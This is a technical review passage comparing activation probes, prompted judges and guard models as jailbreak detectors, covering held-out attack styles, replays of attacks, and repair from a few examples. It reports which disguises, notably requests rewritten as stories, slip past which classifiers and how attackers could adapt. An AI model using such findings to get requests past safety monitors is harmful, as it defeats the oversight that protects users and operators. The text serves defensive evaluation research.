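*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) presents FrameShield, a jailbreak detector that reads activations. In most cases, FrameShield lost little accuracy on jailbreaks whose harmful goals were absent from its calibration data. This test changed only the requests and not how the requests were disguised, so it doesn't show how FrameShield would handle a new disguise.

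The boundary between a new template and a new style depends on how researchers group attacks. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, uses five groups: attacks written by hand, found by automated search, written by another language model, hidden inside innocent-looking text, or spread over several turns. Under this scheme, two ways of hiding a request in innocent-looking text belong to the same style, but another study might count them as two and report a harder test.

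Average recall over several styles can be misleading, because attackers choose the style. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of attacks in each of nine styles and 10% in a tenth. Its average recall is 86.5%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth style gets past it 90% of the time.

The number of styles in a test also matters more than the number of prompts. If a classifier handles all n held-out styles, the exact form of the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the share of styles that would defeat it.

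| Held-out styles, none of which defeats the classifier | 95% upper bound on the share that would |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 35 | 8% |

Even these bounds hold only if the tested styles are a random sample of the styles attackers will use. Adding thousands more prompts in the same styles doesn't lower the bounds.

Papers also measure failure in two ways, which Wang, Ji and colleagues distinguish. The pass rate is the share of attacks that the classifier fails to flag, which equals one minus recall. The attack success rate is the share that get past the classifier and also get a harmful answer from the model. If a classifier passes 100 of 1,000 attacks and the model refuses 80 of those, the pass rate is 10% but the attack success rate is 2%. A low attack success rate can therefore be due mostly to the model's refusals.

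### Published jailbreaks and requests rewritten as stories

The Gemini study has the clearest comparison of probes and judges on held-out attack styles. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on a few multi-turn attacks and plain requests for help with cyberattacks, but not on jailbreaks or stories. To test jailbreaks, they applied a list of published methods to several hundred plain requests. To test stories, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 431 requests as fiction.

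Rewriting a request as a story can remove the harm along with the original wording. An attack therefore counted as successful only if another model judged Gemini's reply to the story to be at least as harmful as the reply that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

| Classifier | Plain requests missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Stories missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
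|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Similar probe, highest single tokens | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 25.5% |

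The selected probe missed far fewer published jailbreaks than Flash, but twice as many stories. Flash missed published jailbreaks about as often as plain requests, so the disguises made almost no difference to it. The selected probe missed fewer published jailbreaks than plain requests, which suggests that the disguises raised its score. Its pooling rule may be part of the reason, because it takes the highest-scoring run of ten tokens, and a longer prompt has more chances to score high. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary attention probe, which takes no maximum, improved just as much, from missing 10.0% of plain requests to 2.4% of published jailbreaks. Odd wording or formatting in the jailbreaks may also have looked harmful to the probes.

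A story probably has the opposite effect because it replaces the wording of the request and spreads the meaning over an ordinary narrative. As a result, there may be no run of ten tokens that looks harmful. Flash reads the whole story after an instruction to look for cyberattack requests, which should make the underlying request easier to identify. The study didn't test these explanations separately.

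The mean-pooled linear probe did badly on published jailbreaks mainly because of its pooling, since the same probe with a moving average missed only 3.0% of them. Many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request by adding a lot of text, which reduces the request's effect on the mean, as in long prompts.

The moving-average probe missed fewer attacks than Flash in both held-out styles. But it keeps the highest score it reaches anywhere in the text, so a short passage about malware can flag a conversation with a clearly legitimate purpose. That is why it flagged 16.8% of harmless security questions and three-quarters of harmless multi-turn security conversations. Some of its success on stories may come from their length rather than their harm, and the study included no harmless stories about hacking to test this.

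Flash flagged twice as many harmless security questions as the selected probe, which complicates the comparison between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged exactly as many as the selected probe, and the order still reverses between attack types, with the probe ahead by 8 points on published jailbreaks and Pro ahead by 9 on stories. The probe scored by its highest single tokens flagged about as many harmless questions as Flash. It missed 23.0% of stories, compared with Flash's 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. So much of Flash's lead on stories seems to come from the selected probe's pooling and threshold. The researchers preferred the selected probe partly because the single-token version's results varied much more between training runs.

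The threshold alone can greatly change the miss rates. Kramár and colleagues also published results with thresholds chosen by giving missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The selected design then missed 7.7% of published jailbreaks and 69.6% of stories, and flagged only 2.0% of harmless security questions. Its lead over Flash on published jailbreaks shrank from 6.3 points to 1.1.

With the original thresholds, which classifier catches more attacks depends on the mix. The selected probe gains 6.3 points over Flash on published jailbreaks and loses 21.8 on stories, so it is ahead overall as long as stories make up less than

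6.3 / (6.3 + 21.8) = 22%

of these attacks. An operator can't rely on the mix staying below that, because attackers whose jailbreaks fail have a reason to try stories.

### Replaying attacks that had already worked

Alfano and colleagues tested the Iris Cyber Probe on recorded attacks against Beam, the model it monitors. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, had made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours. Gray Swan's judge classified 1,282 attempts (8.27%) as successful. The researchers then replayed the successful attacks with the probe at its 5% setting.

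The probe flagged 1,171 of the successful attacks before Beam began answering and another 24 during the answer. It missed the remaining 87, so the share of all attempts that succeeded without an alert fell to 0.56%. If only alerts before the answer count, that share is 0.72%.

The probe missed 87 of 1,282 successful attacks, a pass rate of 6.8%, which is the figure to compare with the Gemini results. The 0.56% figure is much lower because Beam had already resisted most of the attempts without the probe.

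Before monitoring, Shade had at least one successful attack for 77 of the 88 behaviours. With the probe, that number fell to 16. The probe missed 87 attacks, an average of about five for each of those 16 behaviours. If the misses had fallen at random across the behaviours, about 55 behaviours would have had at least one. The misses were therefore concentrated in a few behaviours, which need new training examples most. Average recall wouldn't show which behaviours these are.

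Shade adapted its attacks to Beam but got no feedback from the probe. An attacker who could see the probe's alerts would probably evade it more often than Shade did in the replay. The attack style may also have been familiar to the probe, because its training data included other sessions from Gray Swan. The probe caught 89.8% of the harmful sessions in held-out data from Gray Swan, close to the 93.2% it caught in the replay.

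### Leaving out one attack style at a time

A better test of unfamiliar attack styles is to remove each style from the training data in turn. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using probes on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They combined 300 harmful requests with 35 attack methods to produce 10,800 jailbreak attempts, then recorded which ones got a harmful answer. The probes read the prompt's last token and predicted whether the attempt would succeed.

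When training and test data contained the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Probes were then trained on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested on the one left out. Average accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Small neural networks had the same problem as linear probes. Probes on the Mistral model, which had no safety fine-tuning, did consistently better on unfamiliar methods than those on the other models.

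These probes were trained to predict which attacks would succeed, which is a different task from a safety classifier's. Every request in the data was harmful, so a perfect harm detector would have flagged them all and couldn't have separated successful attacks from failed ones. Success also depends heavily on the attack method. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the median method worked on 4% of requests and the best one on 40%. A probe can do well on such data by recognising the more successful methods, but this doesn't help with a method absent from its training data. The results are good evidence that what makes one jailbreak work doesn't carry over to others, but weaker evidence that a probe for harm would fail on a new attack style.

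Alfano and colleagues got a much more encouraging result for harm itself. Using simulated sessions, they trained one probe only on direct requests and another only on adversarial ones, then tested both on adversarial sessions. They scored both by partial AUROC up to a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Training sessions | Tested on adversarial requests | Tested on direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.917 | 0.934 |
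| Direct | 0.910 | 0.935 |

Leaving adversarial requests out of training barely reduced the probe's performance, probably because the probe scores the model's actions as well as the user's requests. Once Beam starts running a harmful command, that command looks much the same however the user asked for it. Monitoring the whole session therefore has an advantage over classifying only the first prompt. The sessions with and without adversarial requests also came from the same simulated campaign and were labelled by the same judge. Changing the source of the sessions reduced performance far more, as the earlier comparison of simulated and mixed training data showed.

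A probe that has learned how harmful requests are phrased is especially likely to miss a new disguise, because the disguise changes the phrasing. To test whether probes had learned phrasing instead of harm, Wang and colleagues trained probes on each of two collections of harmful questions. For all seven models, probes trained on BeaverTailsEval caught more of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections than probes trained on the other collection. But they also flagged 12% to 21% of harmless instructions from a new source, compared with 5% to 11% for the other probes. Their better recall may therefore come partly from flagging more of everything. A test on a held-out attack style needs harmless examples in that style to check for this.

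A team can extend the word-count comparison by testing the probe and a word counter on an attack style absent from both training sets. If both score well, the new style probably shares vocabulary with the old ones, so the test is too easy. If only the probe scores well, the team can test it on harmless texts with the same disguise to see whether it detects harm or only the disguise.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) tested probes on held-out attack templates, but its results can't be used as evidence. According to a note added in November 2026, errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported.

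Testing on held-out attack styles is harder for guards and judges than for probes. A researcher who trains a probe knows which attacks were in its training data. A guard's developer may have trained it on published jailbreaks, and the language model behind a judge may have been trained on text describing them. The benchmark in *SoK* uses nine published attack methods and 1,805 harmless prompts. This is a reasonable way to choose a product, but it can't show whether a guard that catches an attack was already trained on that attack style.

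### How many labels these probes had

None of these tests compares a probe trained on a few dozen labels, a prompted judge and a guard model on a held-out attack style.

| Test | Training labels for the probe | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues, jailbreaks and stories | 3,175 | Two attack styles |
| Alfano and colleagues, replay | About 1 million chunks | Particular attacks, from a partly familiar source |
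| Alfano and colleagues, direct to adversarial | About 150,000 to 176,000 chunks | Adversarial requests |
| Kirch and colleagues, one method left out | At most about 600 for one model | One attack method at a time |

The last figure is an estimate. On Llama-3.2-3B, no attack method succeeded on more than 14% of the 300 requests, so nine methods could supply at most 378 successes. If the researchers added an equal number of failures and kept 80% of the total for training, as in their main experiment, the probe had at most about 600 labels. Of these tests, this one came closest to a small label budget, and its probes transferred worst. But they also predicted whether an attack would succeed rather than harm, so the small number of labels may not be the reason.

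With fewer labels, a training set is likely to miss more attack styles. Sixteen harmful examples can cover at most 16 styles, and they usually cover far fewer because they tend to come from the same few incidents. More labels help with unfamiliar styles only if they add variety. A thousand more examples of one style would make the probe better at detecting that style, but possibly no better at detecting others.

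A prompted judge's ability to understand a disguise comes from its general training, so it isn't limited in this way. It can still be unreliable on new styles: Flash missed 21% of stories, and Flash Lite missed 42%, about as many as the selected probe. If a 50-label probe beats a judge on familiar attacks, that result doesn't show whether the probe will keep its lead on new ones. A team can check with little extra work by leaving one or two attack styles out of training and testing both classifiers on them.

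### Repairing a classifier from one example

No classifier catches every new attack style, so it also matters how quickly a team can repair one after finding an attack that works. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied repair from very few examples. They used six attack styles against three language models, each protected by the guard model Llama Guard 2. They also prepared a variant of each style, which serves as a new-template test of the repaired defence.

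The researchers gave each defence between one and 25 successful attacks in each style. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar attacks per style, aimed at other harmful goals. Three of the five repair methods correspond to the kinds of classifier compared here:

- Fine-tuning updated the guard on the real and generated attacks, together with an equal number of harmless prompts.
- Few-shot prompting left the guard unchanged and put the five attacks most similar to each new prompt into its instruction.
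- Logistic regression classified each prompt from a text embedding, which is a vector that a separate small model computes for the whole prompt.

With one real example per style, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same styles and 93.6% on the variants. These are reductions of about 250-fold and 16-fold, so a modest change to a known attack still made fine-tuning much less effective. Few-shot prompting's performance dropped less on the variants than logistic regression's did, but fine-tuning performed best overall and only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. The test may underestimate that increase a little, because the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat.

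The guard's training data included much more than the one real example. Llama Guard 2, which already had its own safety training, was fine-tuned on about 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless prompts. When the researchers used only the real example, repeated many times, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average across the original styles and variants. With 1,000 generated attacks per style, this fell to about 1.3%. The generated attacks needed no human labels, since the language model wrote them to be harmful. However, some kept the disguise but lost the harmful request, so their "harmful" labels were doubtful. In one case, a request for a bomb had become a request for a device to warn a community of emergencies.

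Training on the generated attacks helped logistic regression much less, cutting the success rate of attacks against it by about half, compared with a ninefold cut for the fine-tuned guard. The result was similar for probes in the earlier spam experiments, where adding one generated e-mail per real one helped, but adding ten or twenty made most probes worse. A linear classifier can only reweight features that another model has already computed, whereas fine-tuning can change the features themselves. This may give guards an advantage when a team has one real attack and can generate many more.

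The evidence on probes is indirect, because Peng and colleagues' logistic regression reads the output of a small embedding model rather than the monitored model's activations, which may represent a disguised request much better. Other studies have repaired probes and judges with a few examples, but they used different attacks and measures.

| Classifier | Real examples of the attack | Other training or instructions | Result |
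|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard, Peng and colleagues | 1 per style | About 1,000 generated attacks per style, and harmless prompts | 1.3% of attacks succeed |
| The same, without generated attacks | 1 per style | Harmless prompts | 12% of attacks succeed |
| Selected Gemini probe, Kramár and colleagues | 41 multi-turn attacks | 3,134 other labelled prompts | 26% of multi-turn attacks missed |
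| Prompted 8B judge, *When Benchmarks Lie* | 3 in the prompt | An instruction that names the attack | Recall on injections rises from 23.5% to 46% |

The table can't show which type needs the fewest labels. The guard's figures are attack success rates, which the model's refusals also lower, while the other two rows describe the classifier alone. The multi-turn attacks may also be harder to detect. The rows do suggest that a handful of real examples is rarely enough. The guard needed thousands of generated attacks, and the probe and judge still missed many attacks after their repairs.

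The three types of classifier also differ in how much work a repair takes. An operator can add an example to a judge's prompt within minutes, and can fit a new linear probe to stored activations nearly as quickly. Fine-tuning a guard takes longer and changes its scores on every kind of text, so Peng and colleagues reset the guard's threshold afterwards to keep refusals at their earlier level. A repaired probe also needs a new threshold. Any of the three could get worse at older attacks, so an operator should keep examples of those attacks for testing.

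Repair also depends on someone noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slower check could identify successful jailbreaks after the model had answered. They warn that rapid repair isn't enough where one harmful answer can cause serious damage, because the first successful attack does its harm before anyone can label it.
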